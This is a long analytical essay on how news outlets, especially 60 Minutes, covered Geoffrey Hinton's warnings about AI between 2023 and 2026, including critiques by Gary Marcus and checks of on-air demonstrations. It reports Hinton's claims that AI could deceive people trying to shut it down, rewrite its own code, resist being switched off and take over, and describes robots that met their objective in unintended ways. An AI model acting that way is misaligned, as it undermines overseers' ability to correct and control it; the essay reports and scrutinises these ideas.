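After 1 May, reporters went back to the March interview. Fortune's story on the resignation quoted Hinton's remark that "You don't want some big for-profit companies to decide what is true." CNBC repeated his remark about extinction. A reader's comment at The Bulwark reproduces a passage from CNBC's story, which says that Hinton "was sounding the alarm even before leaving Google" and ends its quotation of him at "That's all I'll say". "Sounding the alarm" is a generous description, since Hinton had laughed and declined to give a number.

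Hinton's words were the same, but reporters now treated them as part of a big story, so this comparison is the closest we have to a test of how much his resignation mattered. The test is imperfect because CBS recorded the interview two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, and the pause letter had since made human extinction a more common subject in the news.

Hinton also drew some of the extra attention in May because his message was new and more alarming. In March he told Silva-Braga that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and that he "wouldn't completely rule" out five. In late May he told NPR that AI with greater general intelligence than a person was "maybe only five years away". In an Associated Press story that Fortune (2023) carried on 4 May, he said he had "suddenly switched" his views.

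Hinton's resignation was probably the main reason for the coverage. It gave reporters a specific event to report and showed that he had acted on his change of mind. PBS introduced him to viewers of *Amanpour and Company* as a man who had "made headlines with his recent departure from Google".

The March interview is also evidence about why he left. A Google employee could evidently say on network television that AI might end humanity. But "That's all I'll say" sounds a lot like the self-censorship Hinton later described to Bennett, although he may have had no number to give.

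### What kept the story going

The *MIT Technology Review* conference came two days after the *Times* article. The programme entry for Hinton's talk, MIT Technology Review's *The Future of Intelligence* (2023), scheduled him for half an hour on Wednesday afternoon. It listed "the hype surrounding AI" and future research as his topics. It didn't mention danger or his leaving Google, so the organisers presumably wrote it before they knew he was leaving. Hinton says he timed his departure with this talk in mind, so the quick second round of coverage was partly his own doing.

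By 4 May, three days after the *Times* article, the Associated Press was already reporting on what he had said "in recent interviews".

*PBS NewsHour* had a different reason to interview Hinton, which was the attention AI was getting in Washington. Vice President Harris had met the heads of the AI companies the day before. The program introduced the interview by saying that concerns about AI had "resonated loudly in Washington and around the world" that week, and only then mentioned his resignation, making him part of a political story that did not depend on him.

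NPR ran a report on Hinton on 27 May, nearly four weeks after his resignation, and the local station Connecticut Public also carried it. The host, Scott Simon, said a reporter had asked Hinton what was driving "his crusade". The report then opened with a clip of the rapper Snoop Dogg at a conference in Beverly Hills, describing how he had heard "the old dude that created AI" say that it was unsafe because AIs had minds of their own. The clip amused Hinton. Snoop Dogg's account is a fair sample of what reached people who hadn't seen the interviews. It turned the "godfather of AI" into the inventor of AI, and his argument about control into one about machines with minds.

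Three days later Hinton signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. He topped a list of hundreds of signatories that included Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to Hogg (2023), *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*. Hogg calls the statement a demand for "urgent regulation", but it doesn't mention regulation or ask anyone to stop doing anything. That probably explains why Hinton could sign it after refusing to sign the pause letter. Signing also committed him publicly to the word "extinction", whereas in his television interviews he had mostly talked about losing control.

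### Why 60 Minutes was ready for him

CBS doesn't appear to have said when or why *60 Minutes* chose Hinton, but the programme was already interested in AI. In March it had broadcast its report on chatbots, with Gebru's one answer. On 16 April, two weeks before the *Times* story, it ran a report on Google's AI in which Pelley visited the company's London laboratory and tried Bard. This made him a natural choice to interview a former Google scientist, and he reused some of the April scenes in October.

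CBS already had two pieces of its own to build on when Hinton resigned. Its news story that week, *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* (2023), included the video of the April report and referred readers to the March interview. Aliza Chasan, who wrote the story, worked as a digital producer for *60 Minutes* as well as for the CBS website.

The break between seasons of 60 Minutes partly explains the five-month wait. One season ended in late May and the next began on 17 September, and Hinton appeared in the new season's fourth edition.

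### Running orders and audiences

Tapper began his programme on 2 May with "two looming crises, potentially just days away". The government might run out of money as early as 1 June unless Congress raised the debt limit, and a policy that let officials quickly expel migrants at the Mexican border would expire on 11 May. The programme then covered several murders and the ethics of the Supreme Court. Hinton came on at 4.42 pm, according to the time marks in CNN's transcript.

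Putting the debt limit before Hinton was reasonable for a daily news programme. The debt limit had a deadline, and missing it could put viewers out of work within weeks, whereas Hinton was describing a danger that might be years away and had no solution to offer. A feature programme like 60 Minutes can choose a subject for its long-term importance, and it put Hinton first in its October broadcast.

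| Date | Programme | Hinton's place | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2023 | CNN, *The Lead* | 42 minutes into the hour | Debt limit, border, murders, Supreme Court ethics, abortion law |
| 8 October 2023 | 60 Minutes | First of four | General Mark Milley, the sports agent Rich Paul, 3D-printed homes |
| 16 June 2024 | 60 Minutes (repeat) | Second of three | A women's federal prison, the actor Steven Van Zandt |
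| 28 December 2025 | CNN, *State of the Union* | First | Senators, authors and a teenager, all on technology |

TheTVDB's October listing, *The Godfather of AI; General Milley; Rich Paul; 3D Printing* (2023), puts Hinton first, as does the programme's podcast description on Chartable (2023). His place at the top is more striking because Hamas had attacked Israel the day before. TheTVDB lists no item about the attack, though the war filled the programme a week later.

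Hinton also benefited from a longer programme. *'60 Minutes' will air for 90 minutes in the fall* (Bauder, 2023) reported that CBS would extend six Sunday editions that autumn to 90 minutes, starting on 8 October. These would generally have two extra reports, which the executive producer, Bill Owens, expected to be "feature or adventure fare". Pelley's opening report was probably not one of the extras, but it had less competition for time. TheTVDB gives a running time of 65 minutes, presumably without commercials, so Hinton's 13 minutes made up a fifth of the edition.

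None of the broadcasters seems to have published an audience figure for its May interview, and there doesn't seem to be one for *60 Minutes* on 8 October. In the 2022–23 season, the programme averaged 8.87 million viewers, according to Adweek (2023). Adweek reported in September that the first edition of the new season drew nearly 11.4 million, helped by a popular football match just before it. On 15 October the audience was 7.3 million, and Adweek noted that *60 Minutes* had been the top prime-time programme outside sport for five weeks in a row, including the week of the Hinton report.

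The October report very likely had between 7 million and about 11 million viewers. Bauder says CBS planned the long editions for Sundays with two football matches, so the figure may well have been towards the upper end. CBS told Bauder that the programme's stories get another 15 million views a week online, but one person can account for several views.

### What other outlets took from the October report

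In May every outlet led with Hinton's resignation. In October the only news was an interview, so each outlet chose its own lead. Hogg's headline in *Fortune* described "rogue AI" learning to manipulate people so that they wouldn't switch it off. This was close to the broadcast, in which Pelley asked Hinton what he would say to someone who proposed turning off malevolent systems. Hogg was less careful about Hinton's career, writing that Hinton helped build Bard, when Pelley had said only that some of his research led to chatbots like it.

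The University of Toronto wrote that Hinton told Pelley about his decision earlier in the year "to sound the alarm". The broadcast script contains no such exchange. The university apparently mixed the news from May into its account of the October interview, an easy mistake, since by then most people knew Hinton as the man who had left Google to warn about AI.

The Daily Mail's account was the least accurate. Wombatech's copy of its article, *Geoffrey Hinton, dubbed the 'Godfather of AI,' warns technology will be smarter*, says Hinton believes AI "will ultimately destroy humanity", but he had told Pelley only that a takeover was possible. The headline also says that AI will be smarter than people within five years, whereas Hinton had said that it "may well be able to reason better than us" by then.

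### Repeats

*60 Minutes* repeated the report on 16 June 2024, according to CBS's *Episode Guide*. The repeat is weak evidence of special interest in Hinton, because the other two reports that evening were also repeats and the programme shows repeats for much of each summer.

The producers made small changes for the repeat. In October, according to a repost of the original script by CBS News, Pelley said that Hinton believed AI would do enormous good "but, tonight, he has a warning". For the repeat, they added "As we first reported last year" to the start of the sentence but kept "tonight", so an eight-month-old warning sounded new. CBS News also updated Hinton's age to 76. When it later posted the report online as part of the "60 Minutes Archive", the description placed it clearly in the past, beginning with "In 2023".

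### His return to CBS and CNN

Silva-Braga interviewed Hinton for CBS again in April 2025. CBS (2025) said this was "nearly two years after they first sat down", though the gap was slightly more than two years. In *Geoffrey Hinton on future of AI*, CBS News credited Silva-Braga with having "introduced us to Hinton in 2023", tracing its connection with him to the March interview rather than to his resignation or *60 Minutes*.

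Hinton was now willing to give a rough number. Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, quotes him putting the probability of a takeover at "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", a slightly narrower range than the one he had offered as a joke two years earlier. He then said "sort of 10% to 20%", and called that a "wild guess". Nolan recounts Hinton's departure from Google as background, but reports no question about it.

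Tapper ended the 2023 interview by telling Hinton, "Come back, we have more questions for you." They spoke again on 28 December 2025, in an edition of CNN's *State of the Union* (2025) devoted to AI and children's use of technology. Tapper recalled interviewing Hinton "right after you quit Google" and said that was when Hinton first began warning the world, though Hinton had already given an interview to CBS in March 2023. Asked whether he was more or less worried now, Hinton said, "I'm probably more worried," because AI had progressed faster than he expected, especially at reasoning and deceiving people.

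This time Hinton gave CNN's viewers the step in his argument that had been missing in 2023. In one short follow-up question, Tapper asked what Hinton meant by deceiving. Hinton explained that an AI needs to stay in existence to achieve the goals people give it, so it will make plans to deceive anyone it believes is trying to get rid of it.

Hinton had also become more critical of the companies, which in 2023 he had thought the most likely to find a way to control AI. He now said that OpenAI had put less and less emphasis on safety and more on profit, and that Meta had always cared more about profit. He thought Anthropic was probably still the company most concerned with safety, though it was also trying to make money.

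CNN opened as starkly as any 2023 interview, with Hinton saying, "If we can't figure out a solution, we will be toast." The line does not appear in the interview that followed, so the producers must have taken it from a part they cut. *Fortune* led instead with Hinton's prediction that AI would replace many more jobs in the coming year (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*).

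By September 2026, Hinton was one of several guests. David Pogue interviewed him and two other AI experts, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, for CBS News' *AI risks* (2026), a *Sunday Morning* report subtitled "Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?" Pogue also asked Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI programme, whether people should take such warnings seriously, a question none of the broadcasters had put to another AI researcher in May 2023. CBS's description gives recent reports of AI "going rogue" as the reason for the item and doesn't mention Hinton's departure from Google. A week later, *60 Minutes* opened with "Who Needs Humans?", a report on AI and jobs. The report's entry in CBS's *Episode Guide* for that autumn doesn't mention Hinton.

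## How the 60 Minutes report was put together

Hinton spoke about 855 words in the *60 Minutes* report on CBS, compared with about 1,080 in his May *NewsHour* interview with Bennett, even though the CBS report was nearly five minutes longer. Scott Pelley filled the rest of its 13 minutes and 12 seconds, mostly as narrator.

The CBS News website has the script for the June 2024 repeat, so the original wording has to come from other copies. Coconote's *Exploring AI with Jeffrey Hinton* is a complete machine transcript of the October video, with some mistakes, such as "benevolent" for "malevolent" in Pelley's question about switching off AI systems. Marcus copied most of CBS's official October text into his critique but left out the opening and the family passage. Amara's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton* has timed subtitles for the first nine and a half minutes.

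The producers changed very little for the repeat apart from the opening and Hinton's age, and they left his answers as they were. They changed the date of Pelley's visit to Google's laboratory from "this past April" to "last year", and the description of Hinton from "recently retired" in the October original to "is retired". The word "recently" had been the only hint in the original that he had left Google that year.

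The October transcript is about 1,865 words long, excluding speaker labels and picture captions. Narration accounts for 775 words and Hinton's answers for 855. The other 235 are Pelley's on-camera questions and remarks, including 37 words in clips from April. These are hand counts, and classifying Pelley's linking lines differently would change them slightly.

| Part, in order of broadcast | Words, to the nearest five | Main speaker |
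|---|---|---|
| Opening | 85 | Narrator |
| Short questions on understanding and consciousness | 120 | Hinton and Pelley |
| Career | 165 | Narrator |
| Football-playing robots and how a network learns | 175 | Narrator |
| Why nobody fully understands these systems | 200 | Hinton |
| AI that rewrites its own code or resists being switched off | 120 | Hinton |
| Family and retirement | 205 | Hinton and narrator |
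| A story written by Bard | 90 | Narrator |
| Predicting words, and a riddle for GPT-4 | 320 | Hinton and narrator |
| Benefits and immediate risks | 120 | Hinton |
| Safety and takeover | 120 | Hinton |
| Regret, proposals and Oppenheimer | 75 | Narrator |
| Closing statement | 80 | Hinton |

The exchange in which Hinton says that AI might take over is only 55 words long, including Pelley's questions. With the sentence about takeover in the opening and the passage on rewriting code and switching AI off, the total is about 200 words, a little over a tenth of the report. The report spends 170 words on Hinton's ancestors and father. Takeover was still more prominent than its word count suggests, because Pelley raised it in the first minute and returned to it as the last and most serious of the risks.

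### The opening and the first questions

Pelley opens by making Hinton responsible for whatever AI does to the world, good or bad. He then says more modestly that Hinton's ideas "helped make advanced artificial intelligence possible". Marcus complained that CBS gave Hinton more credit than he deserved, and the opening sentence does give him too much. It also gives viewers who have never heard of him a reason to keep watching.

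The interviewer then asks seven short questions in about 50 seconds, and Hinton answers three of them with a single word. He agrees that AI systems can understand, that they are intelligent, and that they have experiences "in the same sense as people do". He says they probably lack much self-awareness at present, and "in that sense" he doesn't think they are conscious, but he expects they will be in time.

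In May Hinton had avoided discussing sentience. He told Bennett that he had a lot to say about it but didn't want to confuse the issue, and he told Sreenivasan that it "just clouds the issue". On CBS he gave his conclusions about it without his arguments for them.

Marcus thought Hinton had contradicted himself, and asked how AI systems could have experiences in the same sense as people without being conscious. Hinton's claims can be consistent, because he was using "conscious" to mean self-aware, and a baby may well feel things before it has any idea of itself. But many people use "experience" and "consciousness" to mean nearly the same thing, and Pelley went straight on to his next question.

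Pelley had heard a very different answer six months earlier, in the April report on Google. Google's James Manyika told him that chatbots only look as though somebody is behind them and that "there's nobody there" (Rev, *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's London laboratory, was closer to Hinton's view. He thought AI might be self-aware one day but definitely wasn't yet. Pelley could have put Manyika's answer to Hinton without interviewing anyone new.

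Pelley ended this run of questions by asking, "And so human beings will be the second most intelligent beings on the planet?" Hinton said, "Yeah." Hogg then reported that Hinton expected AI to become self-aware, "making humans the second most intelligent beings on the planet". The phrase came from Pelley, whose "and so" also made greater intelligence sound like a result of self-awareness. Hinton had told Sreenivasan that discussing sentience didn't help in thinking about whether AI would become smarter than people.

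### The accident born of a failure

Pelley next presents Hinton as a man who set out to understand the brain, failed, and produced artificial intelligence by accident. Pelley says that at Edinburgh in the 1970s, Hinton wanted to simulate a neural network "simply as a tool" for studying the brain, and that Hinton's adviser told him to drop it before it ruined his career.

Hinton gave a fuller account in an interview with the University of Edinburgh (2024). The adviser was Christopher Longuet-Higgins, an eminent chemist who had worked on neural networks but gave up on them at about the time Hinton arrived. He had come to prefer symbolic AI, in which programs apply rules to symbols. Hinton repeatedly promised to switch to symbolic AI if he couldn't make neural networks work within six months, then asked for six more months.

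He also said that for his thesis he had planned to build a system called LUDWIG, short for "Language Understanding Device Without Innate Grammar", but that he needed working neural networks first. So he had wanted from the start to build a machine that understood language, and chatbots are a less accidental result than Pelley made them sound. The word "accident" does have some basis, because Hinton told Sreenivasan that he had hoped to learn how the brain works and to get better machine learning "as a side effect".

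Pelley then asks when Hinton knew that his faith in neural networks was justified and that nearly all his colleagues were mistaken. "I always thought I was right," Hinton says. The exchange presents him as someone experts have wrongly doubted before, which encourages viewers to trust his warning. But it supports the warning less than it seems to, because Hinton's persistence shows good judgment about a technique, and whether AI will try to take control is a different question.

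The broadcast also leaves out that Hinton had recently changed his mind about whether AI learned better than the brain, which was why he was giving the warning. A viewer who first saw him in October would have thought he had been sure all along.

### The demonstrations and the family

Three demonstrations take up more than a fifth of the report's words: the football-playing robots, a short story by Bard, and a riddle about painting rooms that Hinton gives GPT-4. The robot and Bard scenes come from the April report, and Pelley says that Hinton had nothing to do with the robots. The demonstrations give the audience something to look at, which is hard to do with a subject like connection strengths. They also make AI seem impressive before Hinton says what might go wrong.

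Between the first and second demonstrations, Hinton explains why nobody fully understands these systems. When Pelley objects that people designed them, Hinton replies that people designed only the learning algorithm, which is "a bit like designing the principle of evolution". The algorithm then works on data and produces networks too complicated for anyone to follow. This explanation is probably the best part of the report, and none of the three American interviews in May had included it.

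Hinton says that a chatbot's knowledge "suggests" it has a much better way of getting knowledge into its connections than a brain has. The next line in the CBS script, "a much better way of getting knowledge that isn't fully understood", is easy to misattribute because the script doesn't name a new speaker. In Marcus's copy, it appears as part of Hinton's answer. Amara's subtitles mark a change of speaker there, so the linking line is Pelley's. Pelley drops "suggests" and treats Hinton's inference as settled.

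Hinton then says that AI might escape control by rewriting its own code and would be able to talk people out of switching it off. "They'll know how to do it," he says. Pelley picks up the phrase, saying "'Know how,' of the human kind runs in Geoffrey Hinton's family", and turns to Hinton's ancestors. The danger comes up again only after Bard, the riddle and health care.

Hinton's ancestors include George Boole, whose logic underlies computing. George Everest, after whom the mountain is named, was the uncle of Boole's wife, according to Analytics India Magazine, and so a relation rather than an ancestor. Hinton recalls his father telling him on the way to school that "maybe when you're twice as old as me you'll be half as good". After his father died, the family found his study lined with boxes of papers on beetles, and one smaller box labelled "Not insects" that held everything about the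 family.

Hinton's father, Howard Hinton, was a professor at Bristol who had published 17 papers before he finished his first degree, according to the Centre for Scientific Archives. He died in August 1977, the year before his son received his doctorate. CBS presented him only as an obstacle, but Hinton told the University of Edinburgh that his father had probably saved his career. His father and Longuet-Higgins were both Fellows of the Royal Society, and it would have been embarrassing to get rid of a colleague's son. Hinton called this "white privilege". This account would have linked the family to the science better than a pun on "know how", and it complicates the story of the lone outsider.

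### From health care to takeover

Pelley introduces the next part by mentioning AI's "great risks and great benefits", and the report covers the benefits first. Hinton talks about medical scans and new drugs, and calls health care an area where AI is "almost entirely gonna do good". Asked about risks, he describes a whole class of people who have no work and whom society does not value much. Pelley adds fake news, bias in hiring and policing, and battlefield robots in a single sentence of narration. Covering the benefits first lets the report build from unemployment to the loss of human control.

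When Hinton says that AI might take over, Pelley asks, "Why would they want to?" Hinton's 29-word reply gives no reason. He says he is not claiming it will happen, and that it isn't clear people can stop AI systems "ever wanting to". When Bennett asked almost the same question in May, Hinton answered in about 245 words and argued that power is a useful subgoal for almost any goal. Without that argument, a viewer has to assume that AI systems would come to want power for its own sake.

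Hinton may have explained it to Pelley, only for CBS to cut the explanation. CBS certainly cut some of the interview, because its companion article quotes him recommending "quite a lot of awe" and "a little tiny bit of dread", and neither phrase is in the broadcast. His answer to "why" also sounds incomplete, since it starts with "I'm not saying it will happen". But Hinton had sidestepped the question of motive with Bennett too, until Bennett asked again. CBS hasn't published the full interview, so it's hard to tell whether the producers cut the explanation or Pelley never got it. Either way, the broadcast had room for one, since the painting riddle takes up about 190 words.

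### Oppenheimer and the turning point

Near the end of the report, Pelley says that Hinton "reminded us of Robert Oppenheimer", who campaigned against the hydrogen bomb after "inventing the atomic bomb". The comparison seems to be CBS's own, although the wording could mean that Hinton brought Oppenheimer up. Hinton had once paraphrased Oppenheimer to explain why a scientist would work on something dangerous, whereas Pelley uses Oppenheimer as an example of what a scientist does afterwards.

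The comparison with Oppenheimer fits Hinton as a man who "found the world beyond his control", but it is less accurate about what he wanted. Oppenheimer opposed building the next weapon, while Hinton had said repeatedly that work on AI should continue. Calling Oppenheimer the inventor of the bomb also credits one man with the work of thousands, as the report's opening does. CBS missed a real connection to the bomb as well. Analytics India Magazine notes that Hinton's cousin Joan Hinton was a physicist on the Manhattan Project.

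Fortune (2024) made the same comparison a year later, after Hinton won the Nobel Prize. It compared him to Oppenheimer, Einstein and Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, and then quoted his statement to *60 Minutes* that he couldn't see a path that guaranteed safety.

The report ends with Hinton saying that people may look back on this as a turning point, when they had to decide whether to develop AI further and how to protect themselves if they did. Half of his statement is about uncertainty, and it ends with "we just don't know", as he had told Sreenivasan in May. The ending is calmer than the opening would lead viewers to expect, and much closer to what he had been saying all year.

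### What the format changed

In the May interviews, Hinton had to make his case in his own words, and he spoke nearly three-quarters of the words in Bennett's interview. On CBS he spoke fewer than half, and none of his answers is longer than about 80 words. Narration covered most of his biography, how networks learn, most of the immediate risks and all of his proposals. The narration makes the report easier to follow than the CNN interview, in which Hinton had to cover everything in four minutes, but viewers heard several of his views only in Pelley's summary.

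No other expert speaks in the report. Yann LeCun appears in a picture with Hinton and Bengio, and Pelley identifies him but doesn't mention that LeCun had publicly rejected the idea that smarter machines would dominate people. Marcus wished the interview "could have at least acknowledged that there is another side to the argument". The May interviews were not much better, but Tapper played the clip of Wozniak, and Bennett asked Hinton about the critics who called his warning a distraction. *60 Minutes* had a producer, an associate producer and an editor on the story, and far more time than a daily programme to find someone who disagreed.

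Marcus also complained of "way too many softballs". That is a little hard on Pelley, who asked why people can't understand a machine they designed, why they can't turn it off, and why it would want power. Most viewers would have asked the same questions. But he rarely followed up, and he seems not to have prepared any questions that a critic of Hinton would have asked.

### What Hinton wanted done

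All of Hinton's proposals are in one 30-word sentence of narration. Pelley says Hinton wants three things done now: experiments that help people understand AI, government regulation, and an international treaty against military robots. Pelley doesn't say who should run the experiments or what the regulations should require. The companion article adds only that laws should ensure people use AI ethically, and leaves out the treaty.

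In May, Hinton had made more specific proposals about who should run the experiments, what to do about fake videos and how much to spend on keeping AI under control, but the CBS broadcast included none of them.

The treaty is the most concrete of the three proposals, and none of his American interviews in May had included it. It is an odd choice for a report about takeover, because it would restrict what governments do with AI but would not stop an AI system from gaining power in other ways. On CNN, Hinton had said that agreement on fighting wars with robots would be very hard, but that China and the United States might manage to agree on preventing a takeover. He could still want a treaty, but *60 Minutes* broadcast the proposal he had thought unlikely to succeed and left out the cooperation he had been hopeful about.

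## How well the 60 Minutes report holds up

Within days of the October broadcast, Marcus rewrote the CBS transcript to add himself as a third speaker who interrupts Hinton and Pelley. He had once appeared on *60 Minutes* himself, where he called the output of chatbots "authoritative bullshit". He complained that CBS had not challenged Hinton, making "essentially zero effort to press him on any of his alleged facts".

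Marcus disputed most of what Hinton said about AI's abilities and agreed with most of what he said about its dangers. He wrote that if his own view was correct, Hinton was "wrong about some of the science, but right about what's at stake".

| Hinton's claim on *60 Minutes* | Marcus's response in 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI systems understand and are intelligent | Disputed: they mimic people and make silly mistakes |
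| They have experiences in the same sense as people | Disputed: a chatbot that mentions its family has no family |
| They hold more knowledge in fewer connections, which suggests a better way of learning | Disputed: brains have over a thousand types of neuron, so the connections are not comparable |
| Predicting the next word accurately takes intelligence | Disputed: a big enough database allows fairly good predictions without it |
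| AI is already designing drugs | Partly disputed: it had produced candidates, none yet proven to work |
| Nobody fully understands how the networks do things | Agreed |
| AI could rewrite its own code and manipulate people | Agreed |
| No path guarantees safety | Agreed |
| AI might take over | Not ruled out, but he worried much more about people misusing AI |

Even if all of these objections are correct, most of Hinton's warning still applies, but there is less reason to think it urgent. A system that only mimics people, and does so unreliably, is unlikely to outwit them soon. The urgency therefore depends partly on the report's evidence that AI is intelligent, much of which came from three demonstrations.

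### The football robots

Pelley says that Google's robots "were told to score" and had to learn how on their own. He says that when a robot scores, a message goes back down through the layers of the network saying "that pathway was right", and correct connections then get stronger while wrong ones get weaker. Marcus did not comment on this, but the explanation confuses backpropagation with learning from rewards.

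Hinton had explained at the EmTech conference in May that backpropagation gives each connection its own correction, according to the machine transcript in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*. Suppose the output is too low. If raising one weight by 0.01 would raise the output by 0.002, and raising another by 0.01 would lower it by 0.001, the algorithm raises the first weight and lowers the second by half as much. Both connections may lie on the same pathway through the network, so no message marks the whole pathway as right or wrong.

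This method needs a right answer to compare with the output, but nobody can specify the correct angle for a football robot's left knee at a given moment. The robot gets only a reward, a number that depends on what happens. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google DeepMind trained the robots. Raia Hadsell, who showed them to Pelley in April, co-wrote the paper. A robot acts 40 times a second and a training game lasts up to 50 seconds, so as many as 2,000 actions can come before a goal, and most of them may have had little to do with it.

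To deal with this, the researchers trained the robots to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ were 0.99, a goal worth 1 that came 100 steps later would count for about 0.37 now. One network, the critic, learns to estimate this total for each possible action in a given situation. A second network, the actor, chooses the actions, and training shifts it towards those that the critic rates highly. Backpropagation can adjust the weights in both networks, but the corrections depend on the critic's estimates as well as on whether the robot scored. The robots on the pitch weren't learning from their goals either, because the researchers had trained the networks in simulation and then copied them onto the machines.

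"They were told to score" is more misleading, because the researchers also rewarded the robots for moving forward, interacting with the ball and staying upright. The robots lost points for straining their knees, since hard kicks had been breaking the gears. They learned separately to get up, using key poses from a routine that people had programmed by hand. They then played against earlier versions of themselves.

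Haarnoja and colleagues also tried something close to what Pelley described. They rewarded simulated robots only for goals scored or conceded, without first teaching them separate skills. The robots never learned to get up. They rolled to the ball and knocked it into the goal with a leg. When the researchers restored the extra rewards but still left out the separate training, the robots learned to get up but then stood still.

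Pelley was right that nobody had programmed the robots' style of play. They learned to turn quickly by pivoting on the corner of a foot, and they walked nearly three times as fast as a hand-written program could make them. In ten out of ten trials, a robot moved between its own goal and an opponent that had the ball. The scene is a fair example of machine learning, but it doesn't show that a machine can learn from an objective alone. The rolling robots would have illustrated Hinton's warning better, because they met their objective in a way that nobody wanted.

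### Bard's story

In the next demonstration, Pelley says "We asked Bard to write a story from six words" and reads them, "For sale. Baby shoes. Never worn." Marcus pointed out that the six words are a very old story, sometimes attributed to Ernest Hemingway, and said he was floored that CBS hadn't checked whether it was original. He called the scene a perfect example of parroting and the theft of intellectual property.

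He seems to have thought that Bard came up with the six words. Garson O'Toole of the website Quote Investigator made the same mistake and accused Bard of plagiarism on the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Two days later, after watching the video, he withdrew the charge. His correction, which kept the original subject line, *AI chatbot Bard plagiarizes "For sale. Baby shoes. Never worn"*, explains that Bard had been given the words as input (O'Toole, 2023).

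CBS's October script made this mistake easy because it reused the April scene without saying that the story was already famous. In the April script, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023), Pelley calls the words "a famous six word short story, often attributed to Hemingway", and says the only prompt was "finish this story". *Did Hemingway Really Write His Famous Six-Word Story?* (Haglund, 2013) had already reported O'Toole's research into the story's origins. Hemingway almost certainly didn't write it, because versions go back to 1906, when he was seven.

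In the part of Bard's story that O'Toole transcribed, a man sells shoes that his wife had given him because they never had a baby. A woman who has had a miscarriage answers his advertisement, wanting the shoes to remember her child. (Pelley says that the man's wife could not conceive. In this passage it is the other woman who had tried to conceive for years.)

Continuing a famous text isn't plagiarism unless the new sentences closely match an earlier text, and neither Marcus nor O'Toole produced a match for Bard's. But the prompt's fame makes this a poor test of invention, and six words that Pelley had made up himself would have been a better one. People have been expanding the story since the early 1900s, and readers usually take it to be about a lost pregnancy or the death of a baby. A model trained on their retellings and discussions would probably continue it with a miscarriage. The advertisement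 also comes from the prompt, which is written like one. Bard may have invented the woman's wish to keep the shoes, but viewers had no way to tell.

The October report showed Bard's moving story but also left out evidence CBS already had of Bard's failures. In the April report, Google's James Manyika asked Bard about inflation, and it wrote a short essay and recommended five books. CBS checked a few days later and found that none of the books existed. Marcus was probably wrong about plagiarism, but he had a strong case that the October report ignored reliability.

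### The painting riddle

For the third demonstration, Hinton typed a question into GPT-4 himself. He wrote that the rooms in his house were white, blue or yellow, and that yellow paint faded to white within a year. He asked what he should do if he wanted all the rooms to be white in two years' time.

Only the blue rooms need work, since the white rooms are already white and the yellow ones will be white after a year. Hinton can paint the blue rooms white at any time before the deadline, or yellow at least a year before it. GPT-4's answer, to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones, was right. The answer also included a warning that if he painted the yellow rooms white, the colour might be off when the yellow faded. "I didn't even think of that!" Hinton said. The warning is doubtful, since a good coat of white paint would hide the yellow underneath. GPT-4's last point, that painting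 the yellow rooms would waste resources because they were about to turn white anyway, was better.

According to the script on CBS News, Hinton showed Pelley the riddle "to prove" that predicting the next word accurately takes real intelligence. He already knew GPT-4 could solve a version of it. In May he had told the EmTech audience that the model advised him to paint the blue rooms yellow. He said this was "not the natural solution but it works".

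That odd answer is arguably better evidence than the one on television. A system just repeating common advice would have told him to paint the blue rooms white. To suggest yellow, GPT-4 had to connect what he said about fading with the deadline. This suggests that it could combine several facts in an unfamiliar problem, at least once. It also counts against the idea that the model finds a similar sentence and repeats what came next, though Marcus conceded that language models do more than that.

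One success shows very little about how often a model succeeds. A model that solves half of all such riddles could easily solve one, as could a model that solves 95 per cent of them. With ten different riddles, the first model would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of solving them all, and the second about 60 per cent. Marcus accused CBS of confirmation bias because it showed a success and never mentioned the failures that other researchers had published. Two months before the broadcast, Arkoudas (2023) had reported testing the model on 21 reasoning problems in *GPT-4 Can't Reason* and found good reasons to doubt that it could reason. His title overstates the result, since failures on some problems don't show that a model never reasons.

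Pelley asked whether GPT-4 understands, and Hinton said that it "definitely" does, but neither of them defined the word. The answer also depends on that definition. A varied set of riddles can measure whether GPT-4 uses information correctly in new situations, but no number of riddles would settle whether it is also aware of the meaning.

In a later CBS interview, in 2025, Hinton gave GPT-4 a riddle that it got wrong. Sally has three brothers, each of whom has two sisters, so how many sisters does Sally have? The answer is one, because Sally is one of the two. Business Today (2025) quotes Hinton saying he was surprised that "it still screws up on that" and calling the model "not a very good expert at everything". People who tried the riddle on newer models reported that those models solved it.

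Hinton also had a reply to Marcus's point about invented facts. In a Toronto talk that Marcus transcribed in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, Hinton said that people confabulate "all the time", meaning that they fill gaps in memory with things that never happened. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks one invented fact proves that a system understands nothing, but it doesn't help a student who looks for the five books Bard invented.

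### Whether anyone knows how the systems work

Researchers can now get better evidence by looking inside a model. Hinton told Pelley that people have a rough idea of what a network is doing, but that once it gets complicated they know no more about it than about "what's going on in your brain". Marcus fully agreed, and added that this makes AI hard to debug and predict.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku reached particular answers. To add 36 and 59, the model worked out the rough size of the total along one path and the last digit along another, then combined them to get 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. When writing rhyming verse, it often chose the rhyming word before starting the line. "Just predicting the next word"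 therefore describes what developers train a model to do, but not how the model does it. Marcus's description of chatbots as unreliable mimics looks weaker, since the model evidently did some planning.

The same research supports Hinton's main point. The tracing method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured just part of what the model was doing.

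Hinton's comparison with the brain is a little too strong. Researchers can read every weight in a network, change one part and run the same prompt again, which nobody can do with a living brain. But they still can't explain most of what an AI system does, and Hinton's claim that they don't understand it holds up better than anything else he told Pelley about how AI works.

### Radiologists

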